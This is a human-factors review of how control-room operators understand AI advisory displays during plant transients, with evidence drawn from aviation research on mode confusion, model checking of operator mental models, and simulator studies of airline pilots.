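# Operators' mental models of AI advisory displays during plant transients

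## What control-room operators must keep track of

A transient is a departure of an industrial plant from steady operation, for example after a pipe leaks, a pump trips (cuts out) or a controller fails. Pressures, flows and temperatures drift from their usual values over the following seconds to hours. In a nuclear power station or a chemical works, a small crew in a central control room then has to work out what has happened and deal with it, often with little time. Since at least the 1980s, engineers have tried to help such crews with software that takes in plant readings and offers a diagnosis, a forecast or a suggested action. Such software is called an AI adviser if it does not act on the plant itself. Its output appears on an advisory display, which may be a separate screen or a panel among the existing controls. The adviser helps crews, but its advice can be wrong, so they have to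 understand the adviser as well as the plant.

### Who does what during a transient

Machines do most of the minute-to-minute work. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2015) describe the division of labour in American reactors in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory. Operators choose a target value, or setpoint, for a variable such as the water level in a tank, and a simple controller moves a valve to hold the level there. Many such controllers run at the same time, and each controls a single variable. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down (a reactor trip) when a critical measurement crosses a fixed limit. The crew has little to adjust when the plant is at power and the grid is stable.

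People are still needed to start up the plant, shut it down and make slow adjustments over the life of the fuel. Ulrich and colleagues think they are needed most in abnormal conditions. An automatic controller can make up for a small loss of water but cannot find the leak. The protection system keeps the plant safe, but it does so by stopping production. A crew can fix some faults that the controller cannot, with the plant still running, provided somebody identifies the fault in time.

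Crew roles vary by plant and country. In a typical nuclear crew, a supervisor picks the procedure that fits the plant's condition and reads out its steps, while a reactor operator checks the instruments, works the controls and reports back. Some plants add a second operator for the turbine side, where steam is used to generate electricity. Field operators outside the control room inspect equipment and move valves by hand when the crew asks them to.

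Alarms usually give the crew its first news of trouble, with a light and a sound when a measurement passes a preset limit. Mimic displays give a wider view through diagrams of the pipes, tanks and pumps with live readings. For what to do next, crews rely mostly on written procedures, on paper or on screen. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) note at the outset of *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, written for the American nuclear regulator, that operators follow highly prescriptive written procedures in emergencies. Lesser upsets have abnormal operating procedures, each with entry conditions that define when it applies.

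These procedures work from symptoms, so a crew can often use one without knowing exactly what broke. Thomas, Boring and colleagues (2013), in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, an earlier report from the Idaho project, give the example of a leak somewhere inside the containment building. Humidity rises and water collects in the sump, and the prescribed actions work even if nobody knows which pipe is leaking. Thomas and colleagues conclude that operators still need to understand the plant, because the crew has to be sure it is in the right procedure and some steps depend on the operator's own knowledge, such as judging the size of a leak from how far a tank has drained.

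Crews usually work in a set order. Operators notice symptoms, check that they come from a real fault and not a failed sensor, diagnose the fault, correct or isolate it, monitor whether that worked, and then return the plant to its earlier state. Along the way they brief each other, repeat instructions aloud and verify one another's actions, which catches errors but takes time.

### What an AI adviser adds

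The simplest kind of advice is an early warning. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) points out that a small leak in a cooling system may go unnoticed until some measurement reaches a threshold. By then the crew has lost useful time. An adviser can compare many readings and detect a trend well before any of them reaches its alarm limit.

Diagnosis goes further by naming a cause. The Idaho prototype was meant to use PRODIAG, a program based on the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. For example, if more water enters a stretch of piping than leaves it, something in that stretch is at fault. More recent designs use machine learning. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a display that puts the most likely abnormal state at the top and lets the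 operator open a list of other candidates, each with a confidence level. Cho and Lee have not yet tested it with operators.

A forecast shows the crew how the transient will develop if nobody intervenes. In both designs, it is a countdown to the reactor trip. The time left affects how the crew can respond. A crew can investigate if it has ten minutes, but may have to take the drastic option if it has only one.

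The last kind of advice is a recommended action. Thomas and colleagues' prototype directs the operator to an existing procedure and recommends no action outside the procedures.

An ordinary alarm indicates that one reading has crossed one limit, so it is correct if the sensor works. A diagnosis is an inference from many readings and can be wrong even when every instrument is right. Unlike an automatic controller, an adviser does not move valves, so a bad recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. The Idaho display blurs this distinction with a "run" button that carries out a series of procedure steps automatically. Thomas and colleagues insist that the sequence starts only on the operator's command and that the operator can stop it at any point, which keeps the system formally advisory. While the sequence runs, though, the operator is supervising automation, as with an automatic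 controller.

### Mental models, situation models and awareness

A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works, which lets them explain what it does and predict what it will do next. Operators build theirs from training and experience. Takano, Sasou and Yoshimura (1997), in *Structure of operators' mental models in coping with anomalies*, analysed records of nuclear simulator sessions, interviewed experienced operators, and identified three uses for these models. Operators predict how the plant will behave so they can choose preventive measures, trace symptoms back to causes, and apply ready-made rules that link a particular alarm to a particular response. Only the first two require an understanding of the plant. An operator could follow the rules by rote until a fault occurred that no rule covered, which is bound to happen eventually because, as Takano and colleagues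 stress, simulator training can present only a limited variety of malfunctions.

A situation model is the operator's picture of what the system is doing right now. It draws on the operator's mental model, but *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research for the American military, describes mental models as more static and general, and situation models as needing constant updating. An operator may know how a tank drains and still have the wrong picture of its current state because a gauge is stuck or nobody has looked at the tank for five minutes.

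Having that picture right is usually called situation awareness. The standard definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean and projecting their status into the near future. For the tank, this means seeing that the level has dropped, understanding that water is leaving faster than the pumps can replace it, and anticipating that the pumps will soon run short. A crew can therefore read every gauge correctly and still get into trouble if it misunderstands the readings or fails to anticipate what will happen next.

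### The second thing to understand

All of that concerns the plant. Add an adviser and the operator needs the same set of things again, this time about the software.

Aviation was first to separate what operators know about the machine from what they know about its automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, draws the pilot's knowledge as separate boxes. One holds the pilot's current picture of the airplane, terrain, weather and flight plan. Another holds the current picture of the automation, which draws on a lasting mental model of the automation. Mumaw, who worked on safety at Boeing, complained that pilots learned a limited repertoire of button sequences without any framework for reasoning about what the automation would do. Training covered how to use the automation but neglected why and when. A pilot can therefore know exactly where the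 airplane is and still be wrong about what the autopilot will do next, which is the root of mode confusion (believing the automation is in one state when it is in another).

The separation also applies in control rooms, where the operator's position seems harder in some respects. An autopilot flies the airplane, so a pilot who has misread it will eventually see the evidence in height or speed. An adviser does not control the plant, so an operator's misunderstanding of it has no effect there until the operator acts on that misunderstanding.

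Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, gives the fullest account of what awareness of an AI system involves. She distinguishes awareness of the task and the world (here, the plant) from awareness of the AI itself, and adds awareness of how person and machine are sharing the work. To support awareness of the AI, she argues, a display should show what information the system has taken in, how it interprets that information, what it projects, its sources and confidence, its current state, and how well it can perform in present and upcoming situations. These requirements come from theory and earlier research on automation, and no experiment has shown that a plant operator needs all of them. They are still a useful checklist, because for an AI adviser in a control room they come down to a few concrete matters.

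Operators must keep track of where an adviser gets its data. It usually draws on the same sensors as the gauges on the board, so if a level sensor drifts, the gauge and the diagnosis may go wrong together, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Designers therefore build in sensor checks. In the Idaho prototype, a blue band around a trend line widens as the sensors on a component diverge. Cho and Lee's display shows the results of sensor checks only when the software has found a fault. This saves space, but a blank area could mean either that the sensors are sound or that the check missed something, and only an operator who knows how the check works will keep the second possibility in mind.

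Operators must also keep track of which faults the system can diagnose. The Idaho team tested its diagnosis software on twenty simulated faults in a single plant system, including a pump trip, clogged filters and a failed pressure transmitter, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy (2015). PRODIAG's designers did not want it to depend on a fixed list of candidate faults, so it may be able to diagnose others. Machine-learning systems are more vulnerable to unfamiliar faults. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably in scenarios outside their training, that faulty instruments can mislead them, and that a model trained on simulator data may do worse on a real plant. *Computerized Operator Support System*, the Idaho group's conference paper on the second phase of the work, lists diagnosing simultaneous faults as a feature for future versions.

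Operators can easily overlook whether a diagnosis is still current. The plant's condition keeps changing while the software computes. The Idaho display has a progress bar to warn that the current message may change, and a green circle that pulses while the software runs and freezes if it stops. The circle would show operators that the software had stopped, but not that a diagnosis was wrong.

The adviser may also change. Endsley points out that users' understanding of a system that keeps learning can become outdated without their noticing, so she recommends refresher training. Explanations may help people build a better mental model, but operators rarely have time to read them during a transient. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley treats explanation as mainly retrospective and relies on the display for awareness in the moment.

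### One leak, two pictures

Thomas and colleagues describe a short event in a simulated pressurised-water reactor of about 1,000 megawatts that shows the two pictures side by side. Part of the reactor's cooling water constantly flows through a cleaning loop, where it passes through a demineraliser (a bed that removes dissolved impurities) and collects in a tank before returning to the reactor. A leak opens at the inlet to the demineraliser, and the tank begins to drain faster than the plant can refill it.

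The advisory display reports an unidentified loss of reactor coolant before the tank level reaches even its warning limit. A countdown starts and a progress bar runs. The message then changes to a "99.9% probability" of a leak in the demineraliser loop, with a loss rate of 223 gallons (about 840 litres) a minute and a link to the procedure for excessive leakage. The operator opens the procedure, turns one valve to send the flow around the demineraliser and closes another. The display then confirms that the leak is isolated. Without the adviser, the existing procedure would have required the crew to trip the reactor because, according to the paper, operators would struggle to locate such a leak in the time available.

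Up to this point an operator could manage with one mental picture, because the display matches what the plant is doing. The two had to match because the diagnosis in this version was a mock-up. The developers triggered the fault from the simulator's instructor station, and the display software received the fault's identity directly. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore part of the screen design and is not evidence of accuracy.

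Suppose we add to the walk-through a second, smaller leak that opened at the same time in the pipe that returns water to the reactor. After the crew isolates the demineraliser, the tank level keeps falling, but more slowly. Suppose also that the adviser can diagnose only one fault at a time and its display still shows the leak as resolved.

An operator who understands the plant will see that water is still escaping. To know to look for a second leak, the operator must also understand that "resolved" refers only to the one leak the software identified, and that the software cannot name two. Without that knowledge, the operator may assume from the display's apparent certainty that the software would have flagged another leak, and that the level is just slow to settle. The operator may instead lose faith in the adviser altogether and reopen the path to the demineraliser, even though that path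 really was leaking. Pressing the display's reset button would be unlikely to help, since the same software would start again from the same readings.

The two operators who make mistakes here both read the tank level correctly. The evidence must show whether real crews, with alarms sounding and a countdown running, accurately understand both the adviser and the plant, and whether they notice when the two no longer match.

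## How an operator's model of an automated system goes wrong

In the two-leak example, the operators who made mistakes had read the tank level correctly but misunderstood the software. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied such mistakes since the early 1990s, mostly in aircraft, where the automation rarely malfunctions but still surprises pilots. Their explanation starts with the automation's modes.

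### Modes, confusion and surprise

A mode is one of several ways the same system can behave. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, use a universal remote control to show why modes cause trouble. A viewer presses the VCR button, starts a film, and hits mute when the telephone rings. Nothing happens, because mute works only when the remote is in its television mode. The remote looks the same in every mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button he pressed last.

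A machine's display can be just as ambiguous. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) cites the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. But the autopilot was in a different mode, in which "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute.

Those pilots had fallen into mode confusion, which causes many automation surprises. An automation surprise occurs when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects (Rushby, 2002, *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*). *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe) includes undetected sensor failures among the other causes.

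An operator can also be confused for some time before anything surprises them. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with a machine that has four modes and a user's model of it that has only three. Given the same four inputs, the machine and the model stop matching at the second input, but their outputs do not differ until the fourth. In between, the user holds a false belief and has no evidence against it. In a plant transient, that interval could take up much of the time the crew has.

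### Where the mismatch comes from

Andre and Degani argue that to predict what a machine will do next, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, a way to sense the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to track the current state.

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, describes how pilots can misunderstand the automatic throttle during aborted take-offs in a Boeing 737. Above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays on, and the levers creep forward again if the pilot lets go. Pilots usually practise this manoeuvre at high speed, so they learn a rule that is false at low speed. Such gaps in understanding seem to be common. When Mauro and colleagues asked airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected autopilot behaviour, the share who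 gave only acceptable explanations ranged from 21 to 83 per cent, depending on the case.

In other cases the display does not show the system's state, and even a perfect model would not help. Andre and Degani describe how Degani, driving in slow traffic, set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. When he took his exit and lifted his foot, the car slowed to just below 40. The cruise control then took over, and the car sped into an intersection, which was empty. The controls had looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was ready to take over, so a driver who had forgotten setting it could not tell which would happen.

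Operators can also lose track when a system changes mode without a command, as the cruise control did when it took over. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson calls such changes "indirect" transitions and counts them among the design features that invite mode errors, according to *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999). The operator knows what he last told the machine to do and has no reason to think anything has changed since.

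These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Training could correct the pilots' rule about thrust levers, but it would not have helped Degani, who needed a light on the dashboard.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

Rushby proposed a way to find mismatches while a system is still being designed. An analyst describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as sets of states, with rules for which events cause a move from one state to another. A program then runs the two models together through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence that makes the operator's expectation false. This method is called model checking, and hardware designers use it routinely.

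His example comes from a NASA simulator study. The captain of an MD-88 airliner, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, dialled that altitude into the autopilot. This armed a function called altitude capture, which was supposed to stop the climb at 5,000. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched itself into a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode. With capture already disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb. The airplane passed 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain stepped in. The only sign that adjusting the climb rate could now cancel the level-off was a small window on the panel that had gone blank.

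Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. One is the pitch mode, meaning the way the airplane is climbing or holding its altitude, and the other is whether capture is armed. The pilot's model adds a third variable, which is whether the pilot expects the airplane to stop at the chosen altitude. In that model, the expectation ends only when the airplane arrives or when the pilot cancels the capture himself. Machine and model agree as long as the following holds:

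*pilot expects a capture = (capture is armed) OR (autopilot is in levelling-off mode)*

The program searches for a sequence of events that makes one side true and the other false. In 0.24 seconds, it found the sequence that occurred in the simulator: the pilot arms capture, the airplane nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb rate.

Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this flaw by hand and suggested a repair. When Rushby ran his program on the repaired design, it found a second surprise, because selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. After he corrected that, the program found a third, in which pressing the capture button a second time close to the target no longer stopped the airplane from levelling off. It found no more surprises after a further change. Rushby says he does not know how closely his version matches the real autopilot,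 so these are faults in a simplified design.

Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar method. As Bredereke and Lankenau describe it, Degani and Heymann model the machine and the user separately, combine the models so that each state pairs a machine state with a user state, and search for pairs that indicate confusion. They also proposed an algorithm that generates the interface and the matching information for the user manual.

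A test pilot behaves far more like a real pilot than a single variable does, but test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The program covers all of them, though with a very crude model of the pilot. Rushby therefore recommends using the method in addition to experiments with people.

Researchers disagree about how closely the two models have to match. Most who use model checking require them to be equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this too strict, because a user who knows that the machine may do either of two things will not be surprised by either. But the user then has to keep both possibilities in mind, and Bredereke and Lankenau warn that this can quickly become too much to manage.

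### An adviser with three hidden states

The same comparison can be made for an AI adviser. In this invented example, the adviser monitors a water tank that supplies a pump. Its screen shows the tank level and, underneath, the most likely fault. The software has three states:

- Live data: the level comes from the tank's sensor, and plant conditions resemble those in the software's training data.
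- Estimate: the software has detected that the level sensor has failed, and it calculates the level from flow meters on the pipes into and out of the tank.
- Outside range: plant conditions are unlike anything in the training data, but the software still names the closest fault it knows.

When a level sensor fails, the adviser switches from "live data" to "estimate". In unfamiliar conditions, it switches from either of those states to "outside range". The operator commands neither of these changes, and the screen looks the same in all three states. For simplicity, this example leaves out how the adviser returns to earlier states.

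The operator's model of the system has only one state, in which the data are live, and includes no event that could change this. The operator therefore predicts that the level on the screen will fall if the tank loses water, and that any fault shown on the screen comes from software that learned to recognise conditions like the present ones.

When the adviser and the operator's model are run together, their states can form three pairs. Both predictions are correct when the adviser is using live data. The table shows a sequence that leads to a false prediction.

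| Time | Event | Adviser's state | Operator's model | Level on screen | Level in tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Normal operation | Live data | Live data | 60% | 60% |
| 1 min | Sensor sticks; software substitutes an estimate | Estimate | Live data | 60% | 60% |
| 2 min | Tank starts to leak | Estimate | Live data | 60% | 60% |
| 12 min | Operator checks the level and decides not to add water | Estimate | Live data | 60% | 40% |
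| 22 min | Pump starts to draw in air | Estimate | Live data | 60% | 20% |

The water escapes through the tank wall, where there is no flow meter, so the estimate stays at 60 per cent while the tank loses two percentage points a minute. The ordinary gauge on the control board uses the stuck sensor, so it also reads 60 per cent and seems to confirm the adviser's estimate.

The operator's model stops matching the system at one minute, while every number on the screen is still correct. From then on, the displayed level may not fall when the water does. The operator is surprised 21 minutes later, when the pump is already in trouble.

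The other prediction is wrong in a different sequence of events. Two components fail together in a combination that was missing from the training data, and the adviser reports a single fault that produces similar readings. The operator then opens the procedure for that fault.

An indicator next to the level could read "measured", "estimated" or "outside range". Rushby tested a remedy of this kind by giving his autopilot a light that came on exactly when capture was armed. He also had the pilot sometimes misremember the state but always look at the light before acting. In the corrected design, the program found no case in which this pilot acted on a false expectation. In the tank example, an operator who looks at the indicator at 12 minutes sees "estimated" and asks a field operator to check the tank. The crew learns that the level is 40 per cent with up to ten minutes left to act.

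The indicator would help little if the operator's model still had only one state. Rushby's pilot already knew that capture could be on or off and needed the light only to show which it was. An operator who has never heard of the estimate could take the word "estimated" for a technical detail. Training has to teach operators the missing states and how to respond to each, by checking the level by hand in one case and setting the diagnosis aside in the other.

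Training without the indicator would not be enough either. An operator who knew that the level might be an estimate, but could not tell when it was, would never be surprised in Bredereke and Lankenau's sense. But he would have to send someone to check the tank every time the level mattered, so the adviser's reading would save him little work.

### Why rare states drop out of the model

Even if training covered all three states, the operator might end up with a one-state model. Javaux attributes this to how often people encounter each part of a system.

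He identified 44 rules for when four of the Boeing 737 autopilot's modes switch on and off. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so he also needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and simulator sessions. He estimates that the full set of modes would have more than 100 or even 200 rules. According to him, pilots cope by remembering a simplified version of the rules.

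This simplification depends partly on frequency. Pilots remember a rule poorly if they rarely see it in action, and they tend to forget a condition of a rule if it is nearly always true. For instance, the altitude-hold button works only if the autopilot is not already following the radio beam that guides the airplane down to the runway. Pilots nearly always press the button when that condition is met, so they remember only that pressing it makes the airplane hold its altitude. Some pilots then press it repeatedly on final approach, when the autopilot is following the beam and the button has no effect.

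People also generalise from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude, and pilots expect the same when they abandon a landing and climb away. In that mode, however, the autopilot levels off only if extra conditions are met, including that the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the airplane when the climb began. Otherwise, the airplane keeps climbing. Pilots seldom abandon landings, and the conditions usually hold when they do, so they rarely discover the mistake.

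Javaux calls these results preliminary. He relied on instructors' estimates of how often each rule came up, and he mostly explained known difficulties, although the instructors also confirmed some previously unreported ones that he had predicted. Laboratory findings are consistent with his. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) argue that people who control a system well see fewer of its state changes, and so can answer fewer questions about them afterwards. Their two experiments found the predicted negative relationship between control performance and question answering. Experiments in *Learning about hidden events in system interactions* (1987) suggest that users start to suppose hidden events when something violates their expectations, so a user whose expectations are met has little reason to look for any.

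These findings suggest that operators could misunderstand the tank adviser. An operator might work with live data for months and see an estimate only once or twice. The screen shows the true level if the sensor is working, but Javaux would expect the operator to gradually forget that condition. An operator who has seen the adviser correctly identify pump trips and blocked filters may also expect it to identify the two together. Javaux studied pilots, so these are predictions about control room operators.

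He concludes that when a condition is nearly always true, the display should signal conspicuously when it becomes false, and never merely by removing something. The blank window in the MD-88 is a clear example of what to avoid. On the tank display, a prominent "estimated" should appear when the sensor fails, because an operator could easily miss the disappearance of the word "measured".

Rushby suggests combining Javaux's account with the formal method by taking the model that the training material teaches, simplifying it as Javaux describes, and checking whether the simplified model still predicts the machine's behavior. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) took up this combination of psychology and formal analysis. For an AI adviser, it would mean testing the display against an operator's mental model with one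 state, even if the manual describes three.

### How far an adviser resembles an autopilot

The MD-88's autopilot kept the airplane climbing when the captain believed it would stop climbing. But an adviser does not operate valves, and in the tank example the damage came from the operator's decision not to add water.

In his test of the light, Rushby checks whether pilot and autopilot agree each time the pilot presses a button. An operator who decides to leave the tank alone presses nothing, so the same check would miss the error at 12 minutes. To catch it, the analyst would have to include "operator reads the level and accepts it" as a separate event. That event is easy to add to a model, but a real control room may have no record of it.

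An operator also learns less from knowing an adviser's state than from knowing an autopilot's mode. An autopilot in altitude hold holds the altitude, but an adviser with live data and familiar conditions can still give the wrong diagnosis. Conversely, its estimate of the level would have been accurate if the water had escaped through a pipe with a flow meter. Mode confusion explains how operators can be wrong about where advice comes from and when it applies, but they must also judge whether the advice is right.

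A more serious difficulty is that a learned system may have no short list of states. The MD-88's autopilot can be described by whether capture is armed because engineers designed it that way. Ordinary software also switches from sensor to estimate at a definite moment, so an indicator can show the switch exactly. A trained network need not change state when the plant drifts away from the training data. It runs the same calculation on less familiar numbers, and how unfamiliar they are is a matter of degree. To show "outside range", designers have to build a separate detector and choose a threshold. If the detector misses a case, the indicator will read "measured" and may reassure the operator at the worst time. Rushby's light could not fail in this way, because it displayed the autopilot's own variable.

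Rushby acknowledges that many real systems have too many states to search, or infinitely many, especially when they involve numerical quantities. His answer is to leave out detail, because the aim is to find flaws, not to prove that there are none. This reasoning applies to advisers to some extent, since three states were enough to expose the problem with the tank. A search that found no flaws would be less informative, because it would cover only the states the analyst had thought of. The analyst can check that list of states against an autopilot's design, but a learned adviser may have no such design.

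Bredereke and Lankenau count two modes as different only if the system's future behaviour could differ in a way that matters for safety. By extension, an analyst could group an adviser's countless internal conditions by whether the operator should use the output, check it first or ignore it. This would only partly solve the problem, because somebody would still have to work out which conditions belong in which group.

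Later researchers have extended the method, though for automation with designed rules. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, use separate models for the person's goals and tasks, the interface, the automation and the surroundings. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, distinguish ambiguities in a system's specification from failures to show the driver the system's internal state. They found 23 transitions with the first problem and 52 with the second. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines an incident involving an Airbus's automatic speed protection, finds that model checking alone has difficulty with such systems, and adds simulation.

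None of this shows whether an operator will look at the indicator. Rushby says that his method does not cover problems of attention or of recalling the right mental model. His forgetful pilot always checks the light, but an operator with a dozen alarms sounding might not. Bredereke and Lankenau also report a criticism by Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they believe the system is in. An operator who is sure that the level is live could look at the word "estimated" and not take it in.

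## What studies of pilots found about mode confusion

Researchers have mostly used airline pilots to test whether people take in indications they did not expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods did much of this work, starting with the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly a whole route without further commands. Pilots enter the route on a keyboard with a small screen, where they can also open many pages of data. For quick changes, they use a separate panel to dial in a speed, heading or altitude and press a button to select the mode that will follow that setting. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are on.

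### What surprised airline pilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots of this airplane at one airline. The 135 who replied had flown it for 944 hours on average. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with a complaint may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares at the airline could be lower, and the incidents the respondents described are more informative than these percentages.

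Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that calculates a descent and flies it. In most of these, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell what the airplane would do next. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they never corrected the cruising altitude in the computer. When the airplane reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, it stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots realized what had happened and started down, the airplane descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path. The descent caused an alert at air traffic control, and the speed rose to the airplane's limit.

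Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Typically, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent too high to keep the airspeed within limits. The autopilot then switched to a mode that protected the airspeed, which could change the climb or descent dramatically. Pilots found such changes hard to follow on the displays.

Fifty-four reports arose because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. One version would reject an entry that another accepted, marking it invalid without showing the right format. This often happened when pilots were short of time, and it contributed to some airplanes missing their assigned altitudes. Endsley warns about AI systems that change after people have learned them, and ordinary software updates had already caused similar problems.

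Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300. They learned the basic operations within the first few sessions, but even late in training many did not understand how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal take-off and still have trouble applying that knowledge to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. The training taught procedures for particular tasks, which did not cover unusual situations.

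### Testing what pilots knew

Sarter and Woods then built a simulated flight around the trouble spots they had found. Twenty airline pilots each flew it for about an hour, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on a trainer with working 737-300 instruments. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience in glass cockpits, which have electronic displays and computerised flight management. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures. In quiet stretches the researchers asked pilots what the system would do next, or how they would handle an event the trainer was not simulating.

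| Task or question | Pilots who fell short |
|---|---|
| Change a route, fly a holding pattern and other routine tasks | Fewer than 6 of 20 had any difficulty |
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the two main throttle labels during take-off | 15 of 20 missed one or both |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 of 20 did not know the altitude |
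| Leave approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | 17 of 20 did not know all three methods; 7 of them knew none |
| Explain how the computer holds speed in its two types of descent | 11 of 20 for one type, 12 of 20 for the other |
| Say where each type of descent ends | 8 of 20 for one type, 11 of 20 for the other |
| Say what follows if the descent beam fails | 46% for a failure above 1,500 feet, 85% for one below |

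Javaux later attributed the take-off result to how pilots practise, but the labels also matter. The label changes to "THR HOLD" at 64 knots, and a pilot who does not know to expect this cannot use it to judge whether the throttle levers will stay back by themselves. Two pilots said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that these pilots would think to do this in a real emergency without knowing why it was needed.

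Some of the failures in the table are less serious than they look. Most of the probes tested what pilots could explain or predict, and a pilot who cannot recite an altitude may still fly the approach safely. A pilot also needs only one working way to leave approach mode. But seven pilots gave a method that worked along with at least one that did not. If air traffic control has just told a pilot to turn away from another airplane, a pilot who tries the wrong method first may not have time for a second attempt.

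The descent beam failure was different because it actually happened in the simulator. At about 3,000 feet, the beam's indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though the researchers did not time them exactly. Javaux advised designers against signalling failures this way.

Experience helped with some tasks more than others. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots could not say what the autopilot would do if they selected too steep a climb, even though survey respondents had often complained about that mode change. Five also switched on approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the airplane did not descend.

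Pilots may be unaware of gaps in their knowledge of an airplane. In the survey, 67 per cent of those with at least 1,200 hours on the airplane disagreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator than such answers would suggest. One participant told them afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The two studies involved different pilots, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that operators' own reports are a poor measure of whether they understand a system.

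These results cannot show how often pilots are confused on an ordinary flight, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to cause trouble. They also did not compare different displays or training courses. They blame both opaque displays and gaps in pilots' mental models, and point out that each makes the other worse, because a pilot who gets little feedback from the automation has little chance to correct a mistaken idea of how it works.

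### Looking at a mode without understanding it

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a Flight Safety Foundation article, describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, even though the display announced every change in the normal way.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, still found mode errors and automation surprises in a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, which had more advanced automation. They also saw more opportunities for pilots to step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They suggest this was because the Airbus system acted more independently and its parts were more closely linked.

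In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) draw on their own studies and other accident and incident research to conclude that surprises are most likely when three things coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the display gives weak feedback. They also found that crews seldom discover their mistake from the display and usually notice it when the airplane does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

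In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to investigate whether pilots miss mode changes because they do not look at the mode labels or because they look but do not understand them. The pilots looked at basic flight readings much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had selected themselves or to notice one that changed automatically.

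One part of the experiment clearly distinguishes looking at a mode label from understanding it. Mumaw and Billman explain in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that the researchers put the airplane into a cruising mode in which it would not begin its descent at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that they had the right mode. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label for the wrong mode and taken no action, so not looking can explain at most seven of the failures. Many of the pilots were surprised when the airplane stayed level and could not explain why.

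Mumaw and Billman cannot say whether those nine did not notice which mode it was, or noticed but did not know its consequences. A larger or brighter label would help only if they had not noticed the mode.

### Automation missing from the manual

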